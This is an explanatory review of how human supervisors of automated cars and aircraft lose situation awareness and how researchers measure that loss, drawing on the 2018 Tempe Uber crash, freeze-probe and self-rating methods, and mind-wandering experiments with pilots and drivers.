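# Detecting loss of situation awareness in human supervisors of automated systems

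## Supervising automation and losing track of it

Automated systems fly aircraft, steer cars and run chemical plants for long stretches, usually with a supervisor, a person who monitors the system and must step in when it fails. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have known for decades that supervisors can lose track of what the automation is doing. This is hard to detect before something goes wrong, because a supervisor who has lost track may look no different from an attentive one. A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 is unusually well recorded because a camera was filming the supervisor throughout.

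### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle's automated system did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped in advance. An Uber employee was alone in the vehicle, in the driver's seat. Uber required her to monitor the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take control in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the trip from video, phone records and the vehicle's own data.

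The operator's phone account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on an earlier lap along the same road. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final look began about 6 seconds before impact and ended about 1 second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and braked only afterwards.

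The driving system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before classifying her as a bicycle for a while. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her tracking history, so for several seconds it predicted that she would stand still or move along the neighboring lane. It did not register an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed the system to then delay braking for one second to guard against false alarms, and it did not alert the supervisor when the delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gradually, because it was designed not to use emergency braking that could only make a crash less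 severe. Uber's setup also disabled Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving, so the supervisor was the only remaining safeguard.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start a response that prevented the crash. The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet that served as the interface to the driving system, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Well before the crash, Uber's inward-facing camera had repeatedly filmed her looking down, but supervisors at the company rarely reviewed such video, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever examined hers. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

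### From operator to supervisor

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a designer who tries to eliminate the human operator still leaves that operator with the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate. In practice, the operator must monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, and automation makes both jobs harder. Manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also tend to have to take over when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual.

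Bainbridge's argument about knowledge matters more for detection. People who control a process by hand keep a mental picture of its current state. This picture takes time to build and consists more of predictions and decisions they have already made than of raw readings. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must act within seconds has no time to do this and works from minimal information. Automation can also hide a developing fault, because the trend becomes visible only when the controller can no longer compensate for it.

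*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, criticizes the field for treating variability in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, when few of the field's own solutions would work without that variability. This is a useful caution for anyone building a detector, because a supervisor who departs from the prescribed way of monitoring may have lost situation awareness or may be adapting sensibly to changes in the process.

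### What a supervisor can lose

Situation awareness means perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. Each of these three levels depends on the one before. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) recounts the crash of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 in clear weather. While concentrating on a cockpit light, the crew did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. This was a failure of perception. Another crew might have seen the altitude falling but taken it for a planned descent, which is a failure of understanding. A third might have understood that the autopilot was off but misjudged how little time remained before impact, which is a failure of anticipation.

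A supervisor is out of the loop when they no longer follow an automated process well enough to notice or correct its failures. The phrase probably comes from the control loop in engineering, in which a controller senses the state of a system and acts on it. Authors have used it loosely, for anything from taking one's hands off the wheel to daydreaming. A working group of researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan tried to settle its meaning for driving in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018), which distinguishes three conditions. A driver in the loop controls the car and monitors the situation. A driver on the loop has handed over control but still monitors. A driver out of the loop has stopped monitoring, whether or not their hands are on the wheel. The group regards these conditions as regions on a continuum, and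 it counts drivers as monitoring only if they both attend to the road and understand how the situation will develop.

The vigilance decrement, the decline in detecting rare events as time on a monitoring task grows, can also push a supervisor out of the loop. Bainbridge, drawing on experiments from around 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Time on task explains little about the Tempe crash, though, because the operator was apparently attending to her phone before the car had left Uber's premises.

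Complacency means checking an automated system too seldom because one trusts it too much. In a 1993 experiment that Gouraud and colleagues describe, people without pilot training worked on a flight simulation that combined tracking, fuel management and watching for system failures. They caught over 70 percent of the failures when they did all the watching themselves. When automation did the watching and they did the other two tasks manually, they caught far fewer of the failures that the automation missed. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only job. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, likewise found complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Complacency therefore seems to require competing demands on the supervisor's attention as well as trust. The NTSB called the Tempe operator's distraction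 a typical effect of complacency. That is plausible, but it is an inference, because video of where she looked does not measure how much she trusted the car.

Supervisors' own thoughts can also compete for their attention. Task-unrelated thought, or mind wandering, is thought about something other than the current task. It can be deliberate or unintended, and people may not be aware that they are doing it. It is often accompanied by perceptual decoupling, in which the mind processes less sensory information while attention is on inner thought. A supervisor in this state can fail to notice a warning light in plain view.

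Evidence that a supervisor's mind has wandered is not enough to show that the supervisor has lost situation awareness. A pilot in level cruise who spends half a minute thinking about a mortgage payment can still give the correct altitude, heading and next waypoint if nothing about the flight has changed in that time, because the pilot's earlier picture of it is still accurate. Supervisors lose awareness when the process changes without their noticing, or when their picture of it was wrong to begin with. Researchers therefore test for the two conditions differently. To measure situation awareness, they use freeze-probe tests, which stop a simulation and ask factual questions about it. To detect mind wandering, they use thought probes, which interrupt people to ask what was on their minds.

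### Routes to lost awareness and the traces they leave

Looking away from the road is the most visible way to lose situation awareness, and a camera pointed at the driver's face can record it, as Uber's did. But a driver who is watching the road can still miss a hazard. When the Tempe system first detected the pedestrian, the car was still finishing a curve. The NTSB noted that drivers in a curve do not typically scan beyond their own lane, so even an attentive driver might have missed her at that moment.

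Drowsiness also tends to have physical signs, such as drooping eyelids, a nodding head or slow reactions. It can reduce awareness at all three levels at once, but it is a separate condition with its own causes. A supervisor can be wide awake and still out of the loop. The Tempe investigators ruled out fatigue.

Task-unrelated thought leaves much less for an observer to see, because the eyes may stay on the display and the hands may continue routine actions. Bainbridge gave the example of industrial plants where managers tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a written log of readings. People can write down numbers without noticing what they are, so a log can look like proof of attention when the operator was not paying attention.

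Over-trust shows up mainly as missed checks. To detect these, an observer must know which instruments the supervisor should have consulted and when, which depends on what the process was doing at the time. Over-trust also makes the other routes to losing awareness more likely, since a person who expects no failures has less reason to put the phone away. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency may free mental resources that then go to unrelated thoughts, but they allow that unrelated thoughts could instead lead to complacency.

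Loss of situation awareness is hardest to observe when the supervisor is watching and thinking about the task but misunderstands what the automation is doing. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on approach to Strasbourg. According to Gouraud and colleagues, the pilots had selected the wrong units for the descent, and the display showed the number without its unit, which appeared only on the selection button. A presentation by SA Technologies, a firm specializing in situation awareness, lists the crash as a possible case of mode confusion, in which the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of a 3.3-degree slope. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree slope loses about 880 feet per minute, so the mistaken setting would make the aircraft descend nearly four times as fast. Pilots who make such an error can be alert, watching the instruments and thinking about the landing,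 and a camera would show nothing wrong. Detecting the error requires asking the crew what they expect the aircraft to do, or comparing their actions with what it is doing.

### How to score a detector

A lapse detector typically uses a signal from the supervisor, such as gaze or heart rate, to score each period of monitoring. A higher score means a lapse is more likely. The user picks a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm when a score exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of real lapses that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of attentive periods that it flags.

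Suppose a detector scores nine periods from one shift. Four were lapses, with scores of 90, 70, 45 and 30. The supervisor was attentive in the other five, which scored 80, 50, 40, 20 and 10. With the threshold at 60, the detector flags two of the four lapses and one of the five attentive periods, for a hit rate of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. Lowering the threshold to 25 catches every lapse but also flags three of the five attentive periods, raising the false-alarm rate to 60 percent.

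Because both rates change with the threshold, researchers often report a single figure that does not depend on it, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen lapse higher than a randomly chosen attentive period. The four lapses and five attentive periods here form 20 pairs. The lapse that scored 90 scored higher than all five attentive periods, the 70 higher than four, the 45 higher than three and the 30 higher than two. The lapse therefore scored higher in 14 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

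None of the three figures reflects how rare lapses are. If only 10 of 1,000 periods contained lapses, the same detector with its threshold at 60 would catch about 5 of them and raise about 198 false alarms. The figures depend on the labels, which are the answers the detector learns to reproduce for each period. If the labels come from thought probes, an AUC of 0.70 measures how well the detector picks out reported task-unrelated thought. Showing that it detects lost situation awareness requires labels that record what the supervisor knew about the process.

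## Testing what a supervisor knows

A detector's labels must come from a source other than its own signal. If researchers use gaze to decide that a supervisor has lost awareness, they cannot use those labels to show that gaze detects the loss. Mistakes are also a poor source of labels, because researchers can easily argue in a circle, explaining a missed alarm by lost awareness when the missed alarm is the only evidence of the loss. Mistakes also depend on much besides awareness. A supervisor who doesn't know what the process is doing makes no mistakes while the automation works, and one who understands a failure may still be too slow to correct it. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

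The obvious alternative is to ask supervisors about the process, but researchers disagree on how to do it. Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, points out that new systems often have to maintain or improve their users' awareness, yet testers have no standard way to measure it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, counted 38 tools. Much of the debate is about three of them. Supervisors answer questions while the task is stopped in the first, answer them while the task continues in the second, and rate themselves afterwards in the third.

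### Stopping the simulation

Mica Endsley, the engineer who defined situation awareness in three levels, also devised the best-known freeze-probe test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers first work out what a supervisor needs to know to do the job, then write questions to test that knowledge. They might ask a pilot for the current altitude (perception), whether the aircraft is above or below its planned descent path (understanding), and where it will be in two minutes (anticipation). At an unpredictable moment, the simulation stops and the displays go blank. The pilot answers from memory, and the simulation resumes. Researchers then check the answers against the true state of the simulation or against the answers of experts who had full information.

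According to published advice collected in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, there should be no freeze in the first three minutes of the test, and later freezes should come at random, about three to six minutes apart. Each should last no more than two minutes and include 10 to 15 questions. At that rate, an hour of simulated monitoring yields at most about 20 labels. If a supervisor loses track for 30 seconds between two freezes and then recovers, the lapse may not show up in the scores.

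Suppose a supervisor answers 12 questions, each with three options, and gets 8 right. The raw score is 67 percent, but some of the right answers may be lucky guesses. A guess among three options is wrong twice as often as it is right, so 4 wrong answers suggest about 2 lucky ones. Subtracting these leaves 6 known answers, or 50 percent. This correction works only on average, so a single freeze is a noisy measure of what a supervisor knew at that moment. For example, a supervisor who knows 6 answers and guesses the other 6 has about a 10 percent chance of getting at least 10 right, and a 35 percent chance of getting 7 or fewer.

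A total score also may not show which level of awareness was lost. Suppose four of the 12 questions test each level, and the supervisor correctly answers all four perception questions, three understanding questions and one anticipation question. The total is still 8, but this supervisor has read the displays correctly and done no better than chance at predicting what comes next. The published advice is therefore to analyze the levels separately.

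Researchers must also decide how low a score has to be to count as a loss. A score of 50 percent could mean that the supervisor has lost track, never had a good picture of the process, or faced hard questions. To help separate these explanations, researchers can compare people's awareness when they control a task themselves with their awareness when automation controls it.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, made this comparison with a car navigation task. The task had five levels of control, from deciding without help to full automation by an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control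 they had kept. The loss was mainly in understanding. People under full automation could still report basic facts about the situation but had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

This is a problem for any detector that relies on whether a supervisor is looking at the displays, because these participants had taken in the basic information. Gouraud and colleagues describe a related effect in experiments where air traffic controllers who passively monitored traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft and slower to answer questions about the traffic.

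If passivity causes supervisors to lose situation awareness, giving them part of the work should help. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels of automation for this reason. However, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the results as somewhat mixed on whether a medium degree of automation keeps people in the loop, and notes that few studies had tested the idea systematically.

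### Asking while the task continues

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the task running and the displays visible. The researcher asks one question at a time, and the supervisor can wait for a good moment to answer. The score combines accuracy with response time. A supervisor who already knows that two aircraft are converging can answer at once, and one who doesn't know but is familiar with the display can find out quickly. A supervisor who has lost track has to search. Knowing where to look therefore improves the score, which it does not do in a test with blank screens.

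Its weakness is that the questions become another task. Supervisors under pressure may answer slowly because they are busy, even if they know what is happening. They may also postpone questions until things calm down, so the test tends to miss the busiest moments. Perhaps more seriously for anyone collecting labels, a question about a neglected instrument prompts the supervisor to check it, which may correct the loss of awareness the researcher wanted to record.

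Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT and SPAM on measures including sensitivity, the share of studies in which a method detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, such as one between two display designs. Sensitivity was 85.5 percent for SAGAT across 152 studies, 94 percent in the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, and 64 percent for SPAM. Although SAGAT stops the task altogether, SPAM disturbed people more often. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or affected workload, while none of 11 studies found such an effect for SAGAT.

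These figures favor SAGAT, with some caveats. Different studies tested the two methods, often on different tasks, so the gap in sensitivity does not come from a direct comparison. A test can also fail to find a predicted difference because the prediction was wrong. *Measuring Situation Awareness* notes that the validity evidence for SAGAT comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented it, although they cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. It also cites a critique by Bakdash and colleagues, who warned that selecting results by statistical significance, as Endsley's analysis did, can exaggerate how well a test predicts performance. Finally, a detector must meet a harder standard than sensitivity, because it needs labels that are right for one person at one moment, while sensitivity concerns differences between conditions, usually averaged over many people and freezes.

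### Asking supervisors to rate themselves

In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, supervisors rate ten aspects of their experience after a trial instead of answering factual questions about the process. The aspects fall into three groups. Demand covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Supply covers how alert and focused the supervisors were, how they divided their attention, and how much mental capacity they had to spare. Understanding covers the quantity and quality of the information they had and how familiar the situation was. The overall score is understanding plus supply minus demand. The ratings are easy to collect and do not interrupt the trial, but one score covers the whole trial, so it cannot show when awareness was lost.

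A bigger difficulty is that people do not know what they have missed, and a wrong picture of the process can seem complete. If the pilots at Strasbourg in 1992 did enter the wrong kind of descent, they would have had no reason to rate their understanding as poor until the mistake became apparent. Ratings also reflect confidence, and people may rate their awareness higher after a successful trial than after a failure. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that some studies have found moderate correlations between this rating technique and tests of knowledge, but most have found no significant correlation.

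The two kinds of measure sometimes agree. In *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, skilled operators scored higher than beginners on SAGAT (79.25 against 71.5) and also rated their own awareness higher (23.3 against 17.43). Experience probably improves both knowledge and confidence, so group averages can move together even if the ratings are little help in identifying who has lost track, or when.

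Researchers still rely on ratings. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 students and research staff monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. After about ten seconds of uneventful travel, a sound signalled a hazard, and up to three other vehicles or drones converged on the participant's own. Participants saw this on screens, felt it through a vest that vibrated to indicate direction, or both. When they felt ready, they pressed a key and reported how many hazards there were, where they were and in what order they had come, and then filled in the ratings.

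Average awareness scores for the drone were 15.98 with screens alone, 21.52 with the vest alone and 21.52 with both. For the car they were 21.28, 23.69 and 25.45. People therefore rated their awareness higher with only the vest than with only the screens. The vest may have helped because it pointed to each hazard directly, whereas people had to search the screens. But the scoring formula also affects the comparison. Lower ratings of demand accounted for 3.27 of the 5.54 points by which the vest-only score exceeded the screens-only score for the drone. Higher ratings of understanding contributed 1.95 points, and the difference in understanding between these two conditions was not statistically significant across both vehicles combined. A person who receives less information may well find a situation simpler, and the formula counts that as greater awareness.

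The study can show how participants felt about the three interfaces, but not which one left them better informed. Each participant tried all three, and the order varied between participants, so differences between people or practice are unlikely to explain the result. Comparing participants' reports of the hazards with the locations recorded by the simulation could have shown which interface informed them better, but Wang and colleagues did not publish how accurate the reports were. The study also provides little evidence about losing awareness during long monitoring, because each trial was short and a sound announced the danger. The demand ratings correlated with a separate workload questionnaire at between 0.55 and 0.90, so it is doubtful that this part of the score measures awareness at all.

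### Objections to freeze-probe tests

SAGAT checks answers against facts, but its critics doubt that it captures everything a supervisor knows. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (De Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) lists six problems with freeze-probe methods. One is that these methods measure only what people remember and can explicitly recall. A supervisor who can glance at the fuel level has little reason to memorize it, and blanking the screen removes the display they were sensibly relying on. In the same paper, an experiment with dials found only a weak link between freeze-probe scores and how well people detected events.

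Endsley replies that SAGAT scores show no relationship with working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind for a short time. If SAGAT were mostly a memory test, people with better memories should score higher. This answers part of the objection by suggesting that memory capacity does not drive the scores, but supervisors may still act on knowledge that they cannot put into words or never needed to store.

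Another objection is that the interruption changes what it is meant to measure. The human factors researchers Sarter and Woods argued that the questions prompt people to recall things they were not thinking about and change their view of what is relevant. Defenders cite the 11 studies in which freezes did not worsen performance or workload. But a supervisor's performance could stay the same while their attention shifts toward the topics of the last questions. Random timing and a wide range of questions make the test harder to prepare for, but they do not rule out this shift.

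The choice of questions is harder to defend because it rests on expert judgment. A supervisor can fail questions about facts that do not matter at that moment, or pass them all and still misunderstand the one automated mode that is about to cause trouble. Bainbridge observed that an operator's mental picture consists largely of predictions and decisions, which suggests that a test mainly about instrument readings would miss much of it. Defenders of SAGAT recommend deriving the questions from a detailed analysis of the supervisor's goals, and *Measuring Situation Awareness* urges researchers to publish their questions so that others can judge them. Evidence on the test's reliability is thin. In one study of nursing students, a measure of agreement among the questions ranged from 0.373 to 0.723, where 1 is perfect agreement. Low agreement may not be a flaw in a test of separate facts, since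 a pilot can know the altitude but not the fuel level, but it makes a single overall score hard to interpret.

SAGAT requires freezing the task, which is impossible with a real aircraft in flight. Its defenders accept this and see it as a tool for simulators, where researchers can also stage failures that would be too dangerous in practice. A detector trained on SAGAT scores therefore learns from people who know that they are in a simulator, that nothing they miss can hurt anyone, and that someone will soon ask them what is going on. They may well monitor more carefully than a supervisor on an ordinary night shift. Researchers can ask SPAM-style questions during real work, but the questions still compete for the supervisor's attention.

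## Whether wandering thoughts mean lost awareness

In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, a set of interviews with Tesla users, one driver described a highway trip with 200 kilometers to go before the next exit. The driver was listening to music and not paying attention when the car signaled and began to leave the highway. Taking this for a fault, the driver switched the system off, then looked at the map and saw that the car had been taking the right exit. The driver's attention had left the task, and the driver no longer knew where the car was on its route or why it was turning. If the two always went together, researchers could detect lost awareness just by asking people what they were thinking about. But there are four possible combinations:

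| | Knows the state of the process | Has lost track of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Thoughts on the task** | A pilot works out where a descent should begin and starts it on time | The Eastern Air Lines crew concentrate on a cockpit light while the aircraft slowly descends |
| **Thoughts elsewhere** | A pilot waiting for the next instruction thinks about dinner but can still give the altitude and heading | The Tesla driver mistakes the correct exit for a fault |

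A detector of task-unrelated thought would raise a false alarm for the pilot thinking about dinner and miss the Eastern crew, because they were concentrating on their aircraft.

Even if people report their thoughts accurately, unrelated thought makes a supervisor lose awareness only if the supervisor takes in less of what the displays show, the process changes in a relevant way during that time, the supervisor misses the change, and they don't catch up before they need the information. Suppose a relevant change occurs during 30 percent of episodes of unrelated thought, the supervisor misses half of these changes, and half of the missed changes are still unnoticed a minute later. Only 7.5 percent of episodes would then leave the supervisor with an outdated picture after a minute. If the process were busier and a change occurred during 90 percent of episodes, with the other rates unchanged,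 the figure would be 22.5 percent. The same answer to a thought probe can therefore indicate a different likelihood of lost awareness in level cruise than in a crowded descent.

### Taking in less

Good evidence shows that people process less of their surroundings during unrelated thought. *The Mind-Wandering Phenomenon While Driving* (Voinea, Gîrbacia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 studies. In simulators, drivers who reported unrelated thoughts braked 200 to 300 milliseconds later and strayed 0.3 to 0.5 meters further in their lane. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 22 feet in a quarter of a second, so the delay could matter in an emergency. But the delay doesn't show that these drivers had lost track of the traffic, since a driver can know exactly what is ahead and still brake a little late.

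Most studies of mind-wandering compare moments when people report unrelated thoughts with moments when they do not, so tiredness or boredom could explain part of the difference. Researchers can address this by triggering the thoughts deliberately. In *A New Protocol to Study Mind-Wandering for Air Traffic Controllers*, 16 people performed a simulated air traffic control task while researchers gave them cues meant to bring back personal memories. The cues worked for half of the participants, and responses when clearing aircraft to an altitude slowed by a median of 0.74 seconds. This is more direct evidence that unrelated thoughts slow people down, but the sample was small and the cues themselves may have been distracting.

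People are also less likely to recognize words and pictures they first saw during unrelated thought, according to *The Costs and Benefits of Mind-Wandering*, a 2026 review by Shelat and Schooler. In one experiment, the deeper people said they had been in such thought while viewing a scene, the fewer of its objects they could later draw. These effects could lower scores on freeze-probe tests, which rely on memory. Still, people can learn during unrelated thought. In another experiment that Shelat and Schooler describe, targets appeared in a partly predictable sequence, and people seemed to learn the hidden pattern more efficiently during unrelated thought, even though they responded less accurately.

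### Pilots in a simulator

Whether people miss something important depends on when their minds wander. Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler examined this in two experiments with airline pilots. They published the first in 2014 and the follow-up, *Vigilance impossible*, in 2015.

In the 2014 experiment, 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a simulated arrival into New York's John F. Kennedy airport. They had to cross one point on the route at 16,000 feet and a later one at 6,000 feet and 250 knots. The flight computer always steered the aircraft along the route, but pilots could choose between two levels of automation for the descent. At the higher level, the computer also calculated when to start descending and how to meet the altitude and speed targets. At the lower level, pilots made those decisions and entered each target themselves.

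Every two minutes, the experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They could choose the task at hand, something else about the flight (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated to the flight. Each pilot answered eight times, giving 144 answers, and 26 of these (18 percent) were unrelated to the flight.

| Situation when the question came | Answers | Task at hand | Other thoughts about the flight | Unrelated thoughts |
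|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the altitude and speed targets | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Missing a target | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Hands off the automation controls | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |
| Hands on the automation controls | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Higher level of automation | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Lower level of automation | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |

The level of automation made little difference to how often pilots thought about something unrelated to the flight. With more automation, they thought less about the task at hand and more about the rest of the flight, as designers hope. Unrelated thoughts were common when the flight was going to plan and rare when it was not. The two researchers suggested that pilots are disciplined about choosing safe moments to let their minds wander.

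These findings are tentative because the counts are small. The 7 percent for flights that were missing a target represents two answers, and the 2 percent for hands on the controls one. Pilots also chose the level of automation themselves and seldom chose the lower one. Those who were missing a target were more likely to be handling the controls, so the data cannot show whether missing the target or handling the controls kept their minds on the flight.

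Pilots who were missing a target reported less unrelated thought, but this does not rule out that such thought made them lose awareness and miss the target, because the questions may have come too late to detect it. A pilot who had been thinking about a vacation and noticed late that the aircraft was too high might have been struggling to correct it when the question came, and would then have reported thinking about the task. A test of what the pilots knew could have helped to settle this, but the researchers did not include one because they feared that it would reveal the purpose of the study and influence the answers.

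### When drifting leads to a miss

The 2015 experiment measured how well sixteen 747-400 pilots monitored a flight while a colleague beside them flew. The pilots had to call out as the aircraft approached or left its assigned altitudes during two arrivals and one approach, which lasted 16.5 minutes on average. They missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 percent, and only one pilot made all nine. About every two minutes, the experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the flight, and in 36 percent of their answers they said they were not.

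During an arrival, pilots follow a published series of altitudes, so the next callout is always pending. During an approach, they wait for a controller to assign each altitude, which gives them breaks. Casner and Schooler compared each callout with the next report of what the pilot was thinking. On arrival, pilots had made 91 percent of the callouts that came before a report of flight-related thought (53 of 58) and 68 percent of those that came before a report of unrelated thought (15 of 22). On approach the pattern reversed, and pilots had made 70 percent of the callouts before reports of flight-related thought (16 of 23) and 92 percent of those before reports of unrelated thought (12 of 13). This reversal would be hard to explain if unrelated thought always meant lost awareness.

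Casner and Schooler argue that pilots on approach fitted their unrelated thoughts into the breaks. On approach, 84 percent of the reports of unrelated thought came during breaks, but so did 81 of the 110 probes, or 74 percent, so pilots whose thoughts drifted at random would have come fairly close to the same figure. On arrival, 39 percent of the reports of unrelated thought and 31 percent of the probes came during breaks. Pilots therefore showed some preference for safe moments, but the schedule of the flight accounts for most of the difference between the two phases. A detector could take into account whether a callout is pending without assuming that pilots time their lapses well.

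It is also unclear whether the wandering thoughts or the missed callouts came first. Only the thought reports made after a callout predicted whether the pilot had made it. Casner and Schooler suggest that probes before a callout may have reminded pilots to make it. Alternatively, pilots who realize that they have just missed a callout may conclude that their mind must have been wandering. This cannot be the whole explanation, because on approach pilots missed a larger share of callouts before reports of flight-related thought, although the numbers there are small.

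Other duties interfered with callouts at least as much as wandering thoughts did. Pilots made 82 percent of the callouts due while they were only monitoring, but 42 percent of those due while they were talking or operating equipment. Casner and Schooler linked 9 of the 35 misses to other duties, 8 to unrelated thought and 6 to both. They could not explain the other 12. By their accounting, even a perfect detector of unrelated thought would have given no warning of 21 of the misses.

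A missed callout does not prove that a pilot was unaware of the altitude, because the pilot may have seen the number and forgotten to say it. A pilot can also make the callout on time without realizing that the aircraft is descending too fast to level off.

### More unrelated thought under automation

Neither pilot experiment found that automation itself made unrelated thought more common, but the flights were short. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) ran longer sessions in *Influence of automation on mind wandering frequency in sustained attention*. Seventeen volunteers from ONERA, a French aerospace research organization, watched an unmanned aircraft on a radar-like screen for 45 minutes on each of two days. The aircraft met obstacles about every 45 seconds. On one day, the volunteers steered around them by choosing left or right. On the other, the system chose, and the volunteers pressed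 a button to acknowledge each maneuver. If the system turned the wrong way, they had to order a change of altitude. The two conditions required a similar number of button presses, so a difference in physical activity is unlikely to explain the results.

A probe appeared about every two minutes, and participants reported unrelated thoughts in about half of their answers. The rate was similar in both conditions for roughly the first 20 minutes. After that, it rose when the system steered but did not rise significantly when people steered. Time on task alone cannot explain the difference, because both sessions were equally long.

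Gouraud and colleagues suggest that people may have learned that the system made no errors and decided it did not need their attention, or may have disengaged because they no longer felt in control. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018), the same team varied the system's reliability and found that it did not affect how often people had unrelated thoughts, which makes the first explanation less convincing. The pilots in Casner and Schooler's 2015 study reported unrelated thoughts from the start of each flight, perhaps because thousands of hours of experience had already taught them how often they would be needed.

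Performance remained very high in both conditions, even though unrelated thought increased under automation. This is weak evidence that people can keep track while their minds wander, because under automation they could score well by pressing a button after each maneuver, whether or not they had checked that the maneuver was right. Bainbridge's plant operators had the same kind of task, since they could write down readings without noticing what they were. The system made only one error during the 45 minutes, which is too few to show whether people whose minds had wandered were worse at catching it. Gouraud and colleagues did not analyze how unrelated thoughts affected performance, because they had designed the experiment to measure how often such thoughts occur.

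### Declining vigilance

Studies of simple laboratory tasks have used much larger samples. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) reports two studies, with 730 people in total, that tracked each person's unrelated thought and performance during the task. Increases in unrelated thought were associated with declining accuracy and with responses that became slower and less consistent in speed. This is much stronger evidence of a link between unrelated thought and the vigilance decrement than separate studies showing that both tend to increase with time.

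The follow-up, *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025), reports a 10-minute online task in which 310 students watched a stream of digits and pressed a key for every digit except 3. At 15 points, they rated their attention from 1 (completely on-task) to 5 (completely off-task). Accuracy fell by about 7 percent from the first third of the task to the last, while the average rating rose from about 1.4 to 1.8. The correlation between each person's change in rating and change in accuracy was −0.48, a substantial association. Squaring this gives 0.23, so differences in how much people's attention drifted account for about 23 percent of the differences in how much their accuracy fell, leaving most of those differences unexplained.

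The correlation compares people's trends over a whole task, so it does not show that a particular drifting thought caused a particular error. More motivated students showed smaller increases in both unrelated thought and response variability, so low motivation may contribute to both. Poor performance could also influence reports of unrelated thought. In their experiment on automated steering, Gouraud and colleagues discuss Head and Helton's argument that people who notice themselves performing badly may then report that they were off-task. This may be especially likely in tasks like the digit task, where errors are easy to notice.

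A more basic limitation is that the digit task, unlike supervision, has no process to follow. Participants can judge each digit without remembering the last, understanding a trend or predicting what comes next, so a lapse resembles a failure of perception. The decline also may not carry over to working supervisors. In Casner and Schooler's study, monitoring pilots showed no significant decline in callouts over time and no build-up of unrelated thought, possibly because other duties kept interrupting their watch.

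### The missing test

A 2023 experiment by Amre and Steelman, summarized by Voinea and colleagues, seems to have come closest to measuring both thought and awareness in the same supervisors. Eighty drivers watched a 15-minute highway video as if they were supervising a partially automated car. Partway through, the roadside signs began to appear reversed. The drivers also answered three thought probes about their attention. Of those who reported unrelated thoughts, 21 percent noticed the change, compared with 50 percent of the others.

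This large difference supports the claim that people miss changes when their minds wander. But half of the drivers who did not report unrelated thoughts also missed the change, so their answers were not reliable evidence that they had seen it. The test also covered only one detail, which had little to do with driving safely. A driver could miss a reversed sign and still know that a truck was about to merge, or notice the sign and not know what the car would do next.

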